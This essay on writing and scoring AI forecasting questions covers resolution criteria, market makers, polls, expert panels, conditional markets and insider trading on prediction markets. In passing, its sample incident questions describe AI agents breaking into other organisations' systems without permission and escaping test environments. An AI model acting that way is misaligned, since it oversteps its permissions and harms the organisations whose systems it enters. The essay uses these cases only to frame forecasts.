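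Sempere's *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by Open Philanthropy, proposes a "resolution council" that would give its best estimate of a quantity when no other source exists. One question asks for the council's estimate of the computing power used in the largest training run by various dates up to 2050. A council would make it possible to settle many important questions, but forecasters would also have to predict its judgement, and somebody would have to keep it running until 2050. Sempere marks other questions as probably impossible to settle and suggests paying a forecasting group for its opinion on them anyway.

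### Set two dates

A question needs one date by which the event must happen and, usually, a later one by which the evidence must be public. For example, Polymarket ran a contract on whether Strategy, a company that accumulates bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold some in the last week of May. The market was still open, so traders rushed to buy Yes. Polymarket then posted a note saying that confirmation after the deadline did not count, and the contract settled as No. Mint's *How a student’s surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* reports that 1,838 accounts had staked $3.8 million on Yes.

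Traders who defended the decision argued that some bets might never end if late evidence could settle them. A second date, set as a deadline for evidence, avoids this problem while still allowing time for the evidence to appear. This is more important for AI incidents than for bitcoin sales, because developers can take months to disclose an incident.

A question can also require the wrong kind of evidence. Metaculus asks when an AI system, "operating independently", will settle a Millennium Prize problem and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Peer review was a sensible filter against false proofs when the question opened in October 2024. But Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a conventional paper, and the Lean community certified it by computer within a day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann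 Hypothesis* (2026).

A journal version may take much longer. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics in the proof and planned to write it up properly. When the Metaculus question settles will therefore depend partly on how fast people write and referee, which has little to do with when AI became able to solve such a problem. The question would have avoided this by accepting either a journal publication or a certified computer proof, whichever came first. The Clay Institute has a similar difficulty with its prize. Its president told the BBC that the rules date from a "pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to pay.

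### Settle the edge cases

The words "operating independently" cause more trouble than the journal. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account, in which he chose the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right version of it. Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. That could count as a Yes if independence means doing the hardest part, but it would have to be a No if independence means working without a mathematician's guidance, which seems the more natural reading.

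A market on Manifold defines the boundary more carefully. People may design, train and prompt the model, but "no new mathematical insights may be added by people". Alpöge's proof appears to fail that test, because he contributed part of the idea. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations looks closer to passing, since the company set its agents to work on the problem and had a solution within days. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been using OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, on the same subject. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a denial that his prompts could have influenced the system. A judge would have to decide whether to accept a company's account of what went into its own model.

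It would be easier to ask separately whether anybody has solved the problem, whether the solvers credit an AI with a main step, and whether any person contributed a mathematical idea. The first two questions would resolve quickly, even if people disputed the third.

One sentence in a question's resolution criteria can change the forecast substantially. In early 2026, a Manifold market put the chance that the US midterm elections would not count as "free and fair" at 41%, while a similar Metaculus question implied 8%. Astral Codex Ten points out that the Metaculus version said isolated problems need not prevent a Yes, whereas election observers could find plenty to criticise under Manifold's looser wording. Before publishing a question, a writer can check for such gaps by asking a colleague how several recent events would resolve under its wording.

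### When opinion settles the question

Some subjects, such as the overall pace of AI progress, have no single observable measure. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel therefore described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030 and asked its members what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this expected share as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

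A reader objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one forecaster is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that exactly 23% of panellists will call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panellist calls it rapid, and otherwise expects none to. Both can answer 23%, but only the second thinks there is any chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". After the objection, the institute reworded its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

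One of the report's authors defended the method because it lets the institute reward accuracy on a question that no outside source can answer. The institute could keep this advantage by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will choose "rapid", a statement that turns out true or false.

People also interpreted the scenarios differently. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots make coffee in some homes. The critic thought this was far too much progress for the slowest option, while some respondents thought AI had already achieved it. Because panellists choose the best match, "slow" would also cover a world in which AI stopped improving. Readers who want to know about household robots would learn more from a question on that topic alone.

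Even the format of the answer can change the result. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered with a percentage. When respondents were asked for odds of one in some number and given examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was one in 15 million. Two such surveys can be safely compared only if they used the same answer format.

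### What happens when traders disagree

CryptoPotato's *Trader Claims Polymarket Scammed Him for $500K on MicroStrategy’s Bitcoin Sale Market* explains that anyone who rejects a proposed outcome on Polymarket can post a bond, which starts a debate before UMA holders vote. Polymarket can also post clarifications during trading, and voters take them into account. In *Polymarket Isn’t a Prediction Market for the Real World*, reticulating complains, about a market on another subject, that traders who bought before a clarification could not have read it. Two traders who lost money in the market on Strategy's Bitcoin sale have sued. According to ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules*, they argue that Polymarket controls outcomes despite the vote, because it writes the rules, clarifies them and accepts the result.

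Kalshi also issues clarifications. In January 2026 it opened a market on who would "officially lead" Venezuela on 1 June. For months traders favoured Delcy Rodríguez, the interim president. Mint reports that on 15 April Kalshi announced that Nicolás Maduro, then in jail in New York, would win if the market closed that day, because Venezuelan institutions still recognised him as president. His price rose sharply and hers plunged, though nothing had changed in Venezuela. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* recounts that the two exchanges even reached different settlements on whether the rapper Cardi B had "performed" at the Super Bowl.

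The Moltbook lawsuit could easily have caused a dispute of this kind. A trader holding No might have posted a bond and argued that a person was the real plaintiff. But the contract, though it measured something trivial, handled its edge cases well. Its rules allowed a person to file on an agent's behalf as long as the papers named the agent as the plaintiff, and they excluded people pretending to be bots. The only factual issue left was whether a real agent was behind the suit, which court records or credible reporting could settle. A price of 99.9 cents suggests that traders saw little chance of a successful challenge.

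### Rewriting a vague question

The question "Will there be a serious AI incident in 2027?" is poorly specified. It has no threshold for "serious" and no source for settling the answer, so two people could resolve it in opposite ways on the same evidence. An insurer deciding what to charge companies that use AI agents would be better served by four narrower questions about 2027.

| What must happen in 2027 | Source | Settles on | What it would miss |
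|---|---|---|---|
| Agents from five named developers enter the systems of more than ten other organisations without permission | Public statements by the developers, the organisations affected or governments | 30 September 2028 | Break-ins that nobody finds or discloses, and agents from other developers |
| One incident in which an AI system's action causes direct losses of at least $100 million | A court judgment, a regulator's finding or a company's financial filing | 31 December 2028 | Many small losses, and losses at private companies that settle quietly |
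| One incident in which an AI system's action or failure kills at least ten people | The report of an official investigation | 31 December 2029 | Deaths spread over many events, and places where nobody investigates |
| At least 600 incidents | The AI Incident Database's total for 2027 | 30 June 2028 | How serious the incidents are, and any that the press ignores |

The break-in threshold is ten organisations because the break-ins of 2026 reached about that many. A threshold of one would probably trade near 100% and give the insurer little information. The incident threshold is 600 because the trend model for the AI Incident Database implies roughly 630 incidents in 2027, which makes 600 close to an even bet. The break-in question settles nine months after the end of the year because the slowest disclosure in 2026 took about eight months.

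With its edge cases, the first question might read as follows:

> This question resolves Yes if, in 2027, AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI were using or testing, directly or through a contractor, entered the computer systems of more than ten other organisations without permission. A developer, an affected organisation or a government must publicly confirm this by 30 September 2028. Break-ins during tests count, even if the agent thought it was in a simulation. The agent's intentions do not matter. Break-ins that a person told an agent to carry out do not count.

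The last sentence leaves out criminals who use AI agents as tools. They may well cause the insurer's largest claims, so the insurer should ask about them in a separate question instead of broadening this one.

The insurer cannot add up the probabilities, because a single disaster could satisfy several questions. If the forecasts for break-ins, losses and deaths were 40%, 8% and 2%, the chance of at least one would be between 40% and 50%. The forecast for losses matters most for the insurer's prices.

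Later settlement dates also have a drawback. The question about deaths would not settle until the end of 2029, too late for the insurer to learn which forecasters to trust when it sets prices for 2028. Unless the exchange paid interest, a three-year wait would also create a dead zone about 14 cents wide, a range of prices in which traders would expect to earn less by trading than by collecting 5% a year elsewhere.

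## Choosing between a market, a poll and an expert panel

The insurer with four questions about 2027 could ask an exchange to list them, pay a forecasting site to poll its members, or hire a panel of specialists. Most AI questions attract few forecasters, and for such questions a poll or a subsidised market usually works better than an ordinary exchange. No method has yet proved reliable on questions that settle decades from now.

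### Why an order book needs a crowd

An ordinary exchange matches traders through an order book, a public list of offers to buy and sell. A trade happens when somebody accepts an offer. Suppose that on the insurer's break-in question, the highest offer to buy a Yes is 12 cents and the lowest offer to sell one is 30. A security researcher who puts the chance at 25% can't expect to profit by accepting either, so her knowledge doesn't affect the displayed forecast, which remains the price of the last trade.

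She could post an offer to buy at 20 cents and wait. But if a thorough audit finds no break-ins, anyone who reads the news before she does can sell contracts to her at 20 cents when they are worth only 5. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls this the thin market problem. Traders have to agree on which few of the countless possible contracts to trade, and when, so they choose the ones they expect others to trade. In his extreme case, one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they know nothing about it. Nobody will trade with her, so the price never reflects what she knows. Obscure AI questions are often close to this case.

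### A market maker with a limited budget

Hanson's solution is an automated market maker, with a sponsor to cover its losses. It follows a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. If *q*ᵢ is the number of $1 contracts it has sold on outcome *i*, it calculates

*C* = *b* ln(Σ exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*))

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. The price of a tiny additional amount of outcome *i* is

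*p*ᵢ = exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / Σ exp(*q*ⱼ/*b*),

so the prices of all the outcomes add up to a dollar. The sponsor chooses *b*. The larger it is, the more contracts it takes to move the price.

In a yes/no market with *b* = 100, both *q*s start at zero and each side initially costs 50 cents. To raise Yes to 90 cents, a trader has to buy about 220 Yes contracts, enough to make exp(*q*/100) equal to 9. They cost her 100 ln(9 + 1) − 100 ln(1 + 1), or about $161. If the event happens, she collects $220, a profit of $59 at the sponsor's expense. Otherwise, she loses the $161.

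If later traders push the price up to 99 cents and the event happens, the sponsor loses $68 in total. However many people trade, the loss can't exceed 100 ln 2, or about $69, because it depends only on the starting and final prices. With *n* outcomes that start at equal prices, the limit is *b* ln *n*, or $230 for a market on which of ten companies will have the best model.

A sponsor who thinks an incident is unlikely might start Yes at 10 cents instead. If 10% is the right probability, the expected loss is at most about $33. But if the incident happens, the loss could reach $230, so the sponsor needs to set aside more than if Yes started at 50 cents.

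Choosing *b* is harder when few people will trade. A trader who spends $10 on Yes moves the price from 50 cents to 55 cents if *b* is 100, and to 82 cents if *b* is 10. With a dozen small traders, the price may stay near its starting point if *b* is large, but a single person can move it sharply if *b* is small.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, tested the design in the IARPA forecasting tournament by randomly assigning more than 1,300 people to an order book or to Hanson's market maker, both with play money, on the same 147 questions. The market maker was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.211 against the order book's 0.245. (The experiments in this section use the doubled version of the score, on which answering 50% to every yes/no question earns 0.5.) The gap was widest on questions with fewer than 100 traders and early in a question's life,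 and it had almost disappeared by the time questions closed. Traders chose which questions to bet on, so the unpopular ones may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits Hanson's argument.

### Turning many answers into one

A poll has no price, so its organiser needs a formula. The median, or middle answer, is a safe start because one wild forecast hardly moves it. Organisers with more data usually drop old forecasts, give more weight to people with good records, and then push the average away from 50% with

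*p*′ = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ),

which raises the odds to the power *a*.

Suppose five people answer the insurer's break-in question with 20%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 75%. The two lowest forecasts are months old, and the other three came after a developer disclosed several new break-ins last week. The person who said 75% has the best record and gets three times the weight of each of the others.

| Method | Combined forecast |
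|---|---|
| Average of all five | 53% |
| Median of all five | 60% |
| Average of the three recent forecasts | 68% |
| The same three, weighted by past accuracy | 71% |
| The weighted average, pushed outward with *a* = 1.5 | 79% |

The final push away from 50% makes sense when forecasters know different things. If two people start at 50% and each moves to 70% on separate evidence, someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds and reach 84%. But if both have read the same article, 70% is already right. People who forecast AI often rely on the same few announcements, and their low forecasts have tended to be too low. With *a* = 1.5, the 8% yearly chance that Metaculus implied for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have become 2.5%. An organiser should therefore leave *a* at 1 for AI questions until enough of them have settled to justify a higher value.

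Weighting forecasters by accuracy also requires a long record of their forecasts. In the tournament polls, the most accurate of the ordinary forecasters had about 16 times the weight of the median one. In a crowd of twenty, a forecaster with 16 times the weight of each of the others would hold 46% of the total. A handful of related benchmark questions is too little evidence to justify giving one person so much influence.

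### Markets against polls

Philip Tetlock told Penn Today that, in theory, prediction markets should "always win" (*Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*). In 2017 he, Pavel Atanasov and others published the first large experiment on the question, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned them to an order-book market, to polls they answered alone, or to polls they answered in teams of up to 15.

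The market was more accurate than the simple average of the polls in both seasons. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better past accuracy, and corrected the average for over- or underconfidence. The polls' biggest advantage came at the start of long-running questions, when traders have the least reason to tie up their funds.

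*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compared market prices with probabilities stated by the same people. Its 535 traders had to state a probability before placing each order, on 113 questions that stayed open for 102 days on average. The market price scored 0.227 (lower is better), and a plain average of the stated probabilities scored 0.283. Using only the most recent fifth of those probabilities lowered the average's score to 0.249, weighting them by accuracy lowered it to 0.217, and moving the average further from 50% lowered it to 0.210.

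The final gap between poll and price could be chance. Averaging the two also gave 0.210, and the average beat the price alone on 85% of the questions, which is unlikely to be luck. The stated probabilities evidently contained information that was missing from the prices. They were clearly more accurate than prices in the first half of the time a question was open (0.232 against 0.271) and slightly less accurate in the second half (0.191 against 0.185). A market organiser can therefore get somewhat better forecasts by also asking traders for their probabilities, especially in the early weeks.

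The 2017 result partly reflected the market's use of an order book. Atanasov and colleagues later compared team polls with Hanson's market maker on 136 questions and found them close in accuracy. They also ran both systems with superforecasters, the elite group in the table.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

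The difference between market and poll could be due to chance, unlike the 21% advantage of the elite groups. Much of the polls' apparent lead among elite forecasters came from the formula, since moving the market's prices closer to 0 or 1 in the same way improved its score to 0.161. The researchers did not randomly assign elite forecasters to the two systems, so the comparison between market and poll is less reliable for them than for the ordinary groups.

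Some questions need neither a market nor a poll. *Prediction Without Markets* (2010) compared betting markets with polls on thousands of American football games. According to Dana and colleagues, the markets were only very slightly more accurate, and statistical models with two or three variables came close to them. A simple model may also be enough to forecast a benchmark score that has risen steadily for two years, so an organiser should work out the trend before paying for a market or poll.

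All of this evidence comes from larger crowds than most AI questions attract. A typical question in the test of the two market designs had 74 to 80 traders, while many of the AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold had 7 to 40 participants. Atanasov and colleagues advise against an order book when there are about five or fewer ordinary forecasters per question. Dana and colleagues cite an experiment in which multi-round polls beat markets when the information was complex and participants were few.

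A small poll can work well if its members are good. When Atanasov and colleagues kept only two elite teams, with 24 to 28 people in total, a plain average of their forecasts scored about 0.176, compared with 0.228 for the much larger ordinary crowd (lower is better). But a good record in geopolitics is not enough for AI, where superforecasters did worse than the experts in the 2022 tournament, so an organiser should look for people who have done well on several kinds of AI questions.

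### Real money, play money and prizes

*Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared the real-money exchange TradeSports with the play-money site NewsFutures on 208 American football games, using each site's last price before noon on game day. The average gap between price and outcome was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money, and the standard error on the difference was 0.016, so neither site was detectably more accurate. A trader who used either site's prices to bet on the other would have made a small theoretical profit, which suggests that an average of the two would have been more accurate than either alone.

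The researchers suspected that two effects had cancelled out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to do research, but it also gives influence to people who were already rich. On a play-money site, traders can build a fortune only by being right.

Real money may have encouraged little extra research in football markets, because fans can already read about every injury in the newspaper. *Statistical tests of real-money versus play-money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets outside sport. But *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports that Hypermind's play-money market was 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair, two real-money exchanges, on four political events in 2016 and 2017. Servan-Schreiber runs Hypermind, and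 four events is a very small sample.

AI questions are more like political questions than football ones because a good forecast may take days of reading. In principle, that favours using real money. But a small market offers little money to win. With the liquidity parameter *b* set to 100, even the best-informed trader could win at most $69 from the sponsor of an evenly priced yes/no question. For a question with twenty participants, paying people a fee to make careful forecasts is probably a better use of the budget.

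How forecasters are paid also affects what they report and share. If a contest rewards only the top few entrants, people may exaggerate their forecasts, since an honest and moderate entry rarely finishes first. They also have a reason to keep useful findings to themselves. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) suggests paying everyone according to the group's combined score, which makes sharing worthwhile, and not naming the winners, since a public ranking can again tempt people to exaggerate.

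### What an expert panel adds

Experts can take part in a market or a poll, but an organiser who selects a panel can ask the members for their reasons and question them again later. A small panel is also less likely to leak confidential information, which would matter to a laboratory asking about an unreleased model.

A panel can mix specialists and generalists. Servan-Schreiber describes a poll that Hypermind ran for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, starting a year before COVID-19. It combined 500 public health professionals with dozens of Hypermind's best forecasters, and the project's leader later told Congress that the crowd had typically predicted outcomes correctly about three weeks ahead. For AI incidents, security engineers, who know how agents get out of test environments, could replace the health professionals. The generalists may be better than the engineers at judging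 how often a new danger leads to a large loss.

### Questions that settle too late

Nobody can reward a forecaster this year for being right about 2045, so *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying for agreement instead. An organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to try hard to find the truth, her best guess at its median is also her best guess at the truth.

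The danger is that a lazy answer scores as well as a careful one if everyone gives it. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. The remedy is to include someone the others know is diligent, so that they have to do the work to match her answer.

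Forecasters also have a reason to ignore facts that the other group is unlikely to know. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article and shares what she finds, the chance that the team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who each took on ten forecasting tasks. Some received no reward for accuracy, some a reward based on real outcomes, and some a reward for matching a team of superforecasters. Both kinds of reward improved accuracy by about the same amount. However, Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, objects that this wasn't quite the proposed method. The participants were trying to match better forecasters, whom the researchers had scored against real outcomes. Two groups that can only try to match each other might do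 worse.

In a separate study, superforecasters estimated how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Their answers converged, and Karger and colleagues think the resulting ranking of policies holds up in hindsight. The convergence is little evidence of accuracy, because the method rewards it.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check and found the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend any of them yet. Most are so complicated that participants don't understand what they are paid for.

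Reciprocal scoring is also a worry on AI questions because it rewards agreement, which preserves any blind spot the whole group shares. A forecaster who in 2022 privately gave AI a 30% chance of olympiad gold by July 2025, but knew that superforecasters would say about 2%, would have scored best by answering 2% too.

When checking answers is possible but expensive, it is better to check a random sample. Lehmann notes that an ordinary scoring rule still rewards honesty even if there is only some chance that anyone will check the answer. An insurer could ask specialists whether each of 20 companies' records contains an undisclosed break-in, then pay for audits of two companies chosen at random and reward the specialists for their accuracy on those two.

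A chain of short questions is another way to pay people sooner. A panel in 2027 could forecast what a panel in 2029 will say about 2045, the 2029 panel could do the same for a panel in 2031, and so on until the last panel forecasts the event itself. Nobody waits more than two years for payment. A sound forecast today equals the average of the forecasts one expects to make later, so if every panel is honest, the first panel's forecast should be sensible. But each panel is rewarded for predicting the next panel's answer, including any mistakes in it, so an error can pass along the whole chain.

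An organiser can also split a distant event into steps and multiply their probabilities. The early steps settle soon, but small errors in the estimates compound. If each of three steps has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the chance of all three is 51%. Forecasters who say 60% for each step would put the combined chance at 22%.

Nobody appears to have tested either kind of chain on a distant outcome. The 2022 tournament gives some reason for doubt, because participants' accuracy on its early questions had almost no relation to their views of long-term risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that better methods may improve only those forecasts that look one to five years ahead, but argue that even this could save a great many lives.

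### What a safety rule would change

A government considering a safety rule wants to know what would happen with and without it. A conditional market is meant to forecast both outcomes using two contracts. One pays $1 if a serious AI incident happens after the rule passes, and buyers get their money back if the rule doesn't pass. The other pays $1 if an incident happens without the rule, with refunds if the rule passes. Each price is a conditional forecast, the probability of an incident if that contract's condition holds.

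Refunds weaken the incentive to trade. If the condition has a chance *r* of being met, a buyer who believes *q* and pays *p* expects to make *r*(*q* − *p*). If the price is 12 cents, the buyer believes 20% and the rule has a 5% chance of passing, the expected gain is 0.4 cents per contract. A market maker helps because traders don't have to find a partner for so small a gain. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proved that with his formula, a bet on an incident given the rule does not change the estimated chance that the rule will pass. Covering every combination of a set of events also need not raise the sponsor's maximum expected loss, though the calculations can become very slow.

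Even accurate conditional prices may not show what effect the rule would have. Karger and colleagues give the example of a mask mandate. Governments are most likely to impose one when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to turn out dangerous or manageable, and that legislators will get some warning of which.

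| | If systems are dangerous | If systems are manageable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rule passes | 75% | 25% |
| Chance of an incident with the rule | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of an incident without it | 40% | 4% |

The rule halves the risk in both columns, so adopting it regardless of the warning signs would cut the overall risk from 22% to 11%. But if the rule passes, there is a 75% chance that systems are dangerous, and the conditional forecast is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 2%, or 15.5%. If it fails, that chance is 25%, and the forecast is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 4%, or 13%. A minister who compared the two prices would wrongly conclude that the rule makes incidents more likely.

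Karger and colleagues' remedy is to ask what would happen if the government adopted the rule immediately, with everything else unchanged, and to compare the answer with an ordinary forecast. Forecasters then don't have to consider why the rule passed. The ordinary forecast includes some chance that the rule passes later, so it is cleaner to compare against a forecast that assumes no immediate adoption. Usually nobody can settle the question about immediate adoption, because the government doesn't act on the day of the survey, so the organiser has to rely on reciprocal scoring, with all its weaknesses.

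Another remedy is to ask for separate forecasts for each situation that might influence the decision. In the example, comparing 20% with 40% and 2% with 4% would reveal the benefit. This works only if the forecasters can name the situations that matter, and ten yes/no factors make 1,024 combinations. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI forecasters could handle that many. It also reports that at least one company tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

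A lottery removes the problem when the rule can apply to some companies and not to others. If a regulator chose by lot which laboratories had to undergo outside tests, the choice would not depend on how dangerous their systems were. Comparing conditional prices for the two groups could then show the effect of the tests, provided the tests did not change behaviour at the other laboratories.

Researchers can check causal forecasts directly in a simulated world. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv for this, a strategy game in which a player can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. Skill at the game may not carry over to legislation, but the test could show whether forecasters can separate the effect of a choice from the reasons behind it.

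Conditional forecasts have so far had little influence on real decisions. Schwarz writes in Asterisk that Metaculus has experimented with them, but that the people who might use the information have not taken them up.

### Matching the method to the question

| AI question | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which company will top a public ranking next month | An exchange with an order book, if it already has many traders | Slightly overpriced outsiders |
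| What score AI will reach on an established benchmark within a year | A poll of people who follow AI, compared with the trend | Old forecasts |
| A specialised question with fewer than 100 participants | A poll, or a market maker if people will trade often | A market maker whose *b* is too large or too small |
| Whether AI will solve a famous open problem | A poll with fresh forecasts every month and no push away from 50% | Results that laboratories have not yet published |
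| Whether a company's records contain a hidden break-in | A panel of security specialists, with rewards based on random audits | Companies that refuse access |
| What AI will be able to do in the 2040s | An expert panel that answers the same questions every year | A blind spot that the whole panel shares |
| Whether a safety rule would reduce incidents | A panel that compares immediate adoption with no immediate adoption, or a lottery where one is possible | Mistaking the reasons for the rule for its effects |

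## Deciding who takes part: insiders, manipulators and AI forecasters

The people who know best when an AI model will come out work for the company building it. They can bet on the release date unless someone bars them, and some appear to have bet. An organiser also has to decide how to handle traders who want to move a price for their own reasons, and AI programs, which now enter the same contests as people.

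### Bets from inside technology companies

News emerged in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. The company did not disclose the employee's name or the trades, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a Wired report. Wired also described an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, of Polymarket bets on OpenAI since March 2023. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, the pseudonymous accounts people use to trade on Polymarket. It considered each account's age and trading history and the size of the bet, among other factors.

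Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) gives two examples of possible insider trading. In the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser, 13 newly created wallets staked more than $309,000. After the board removed Sam Altman in 2023, a new wallet bet on his return, made more than $16,000 and then became inactive. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports a similar case from December 2025, in which four accounts made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

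None of this proves that the bettors were insiders. Anyone who searches thousands of accounts for new ones with large, well-timed bets will also find some lucky guesses. In Semafor's *Kalshi investigates insider trading, a first for prediction markets*, Kalshi's head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, says the company clears the vast majority of the trades its system flags. Many people online attributed one big bet on strikes against Iran to a Pentagon employee, but the bettor was merely confident and turned out to be wrong.

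The most detailed allegations concern Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, he used confidential company data to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, and made about $1.2 million. KIOS's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) reports that he bet on the singer D4vd to be Google's most-searched person of the year when other traders thought this almost impossible. Google said he had used a tool available to all its employees, so a very large number of people could have done the same.

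### Whether insider trades improve forecasts

An insider who buys a contract moves its price toward the truth, and other people can then copy the trade. KIOS found that users of the chat service Discord had noticed Spagnuolo's account and were telling one another to copy its trades. Semafor points out that exchanges benefit too, because they need accurate prices for news channels to keep quoting them.

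The improvement may come too late to be very useful. Suppose a contract on a model's release trades at 30 cents for 90 days, and insiders push it to 90 cents six hours before the launch. A business planning around the launch gets only six hours' notice. The Brier score for those hours falls from 0.49 to 0.01, but they make up less than 0.3% of the contract's life, so the average score improves by only about 0.001.

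Meanwhile, the possibility that insiders are present can make the price worse for the whole 90 days. Imagine a professional trader who offers to buy and sell the contract all day and thinks the chance of a release is 30%. If one in ten of the people who trade with her knows the answer and the rest buy or sell at random, then a purchase is itself evidence of a release. By Bayes' rule the chance given a purchase is

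0.30 × 0.55 / (0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.45) = 34%,

since an insider always buys if the release is coming and the others buy half the time. The chance given a sale is 26%. To break even she must therefore charge 34 cents for a Yes and pay only 26 for one. If three in ten of her customers are insiders, the prices become 44 and 19. An outsider who has studied the company and puts the chance at 40% would buy at 34 cents but stay out at 44, so the price loses what he knows.

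Semafor argues that firms such as Citadel Securities will not trade on these exchanges if they think insiders are on the other side of the trade. DeNault argues that ordinary users will leave if they don't trust the market, and that Kalshi would not get accurate prices without them.

The case for letting insiders trade is stronger when the information would otherwise stay secret for months. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach of Australia's Medicare portal six weeks before the public heard of it, and a rising price in a market on such incidents could have alerted the government earlier. But it could also have alerted hackers to a weakness that nobody had repaired. An employee betting on the breach would also have had a reason to keep colleagues quiet until all the bets were placed. A duty to report incidents promptly would give the public the same information without these drawbacks.

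A laboratory that wants its employees' forecasts can run an internal market with small prizes. Outsiders then don't lose money to the employees, and competitors can't see the market price.

### What the rules forbid

In the United States, the main rule against insider trading on prediction markets is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's Rule 180.1, a general ban on fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* (2026) explains that the rule covers people who trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. An engineer who read a release date in a company memo cannot trade on it, but an analyst who worked out the date from clues in published software normally can.

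Kalshi's own rules go further and exclude anyone with access to important non-public information about the outcome or any influence over it, even if that person owes no duty to anyone. Read literally, the rules would stop a METR researcher from trading on a question that METR's next result will settle.

Polymarket's rule is closer to the commission's. In NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026), its head of investigations, Shana Bautista, said that people must not trade on information they have "a duty to protect". The rule applies to both of Polymarket's exchanges, but the international one lets people trade anonymously with cryptocurrency. Bautista said her team had always been able to find out who the suspects might be. Kalshi checks identities and blocks campaign staff from betting on elections, but one staffer showed NPR records of trades that had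 got past the block.

The law is still unsettled. Rule 180.1 applies most clearly to these contracts if they count as "swaps", which requires a link to a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. The American soldier accused of betting on the capture of Nicolás Maduro argued that his contracts had no such link. In October 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the charges but left that question for the trial, according to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026). A similar defence would probably be weaker for bets on the release of a major AI model, which has obvious commercial consequences, but it might be stronger for a bet on whether AI will win a mathematics medal.

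In June 2026 the commission proposed a rule that would let it block certain contracts that are easy for insiders to exploit or for anyone to manipulate. This review applies to contracts involving unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming (Congressional Research Service, *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, 2026). A contract on a model's release date seems to fall outside that list. A contract on AI agents breaking into computers might fall inside it, because such break-ins are often illegal, and the commission expects to reject most contracts on unlawful activity. American exchanges might then be unable to list the incident question most useful to an insurer. The commission sent a final version to the White House in November (Jarvis, *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review*, 2026).

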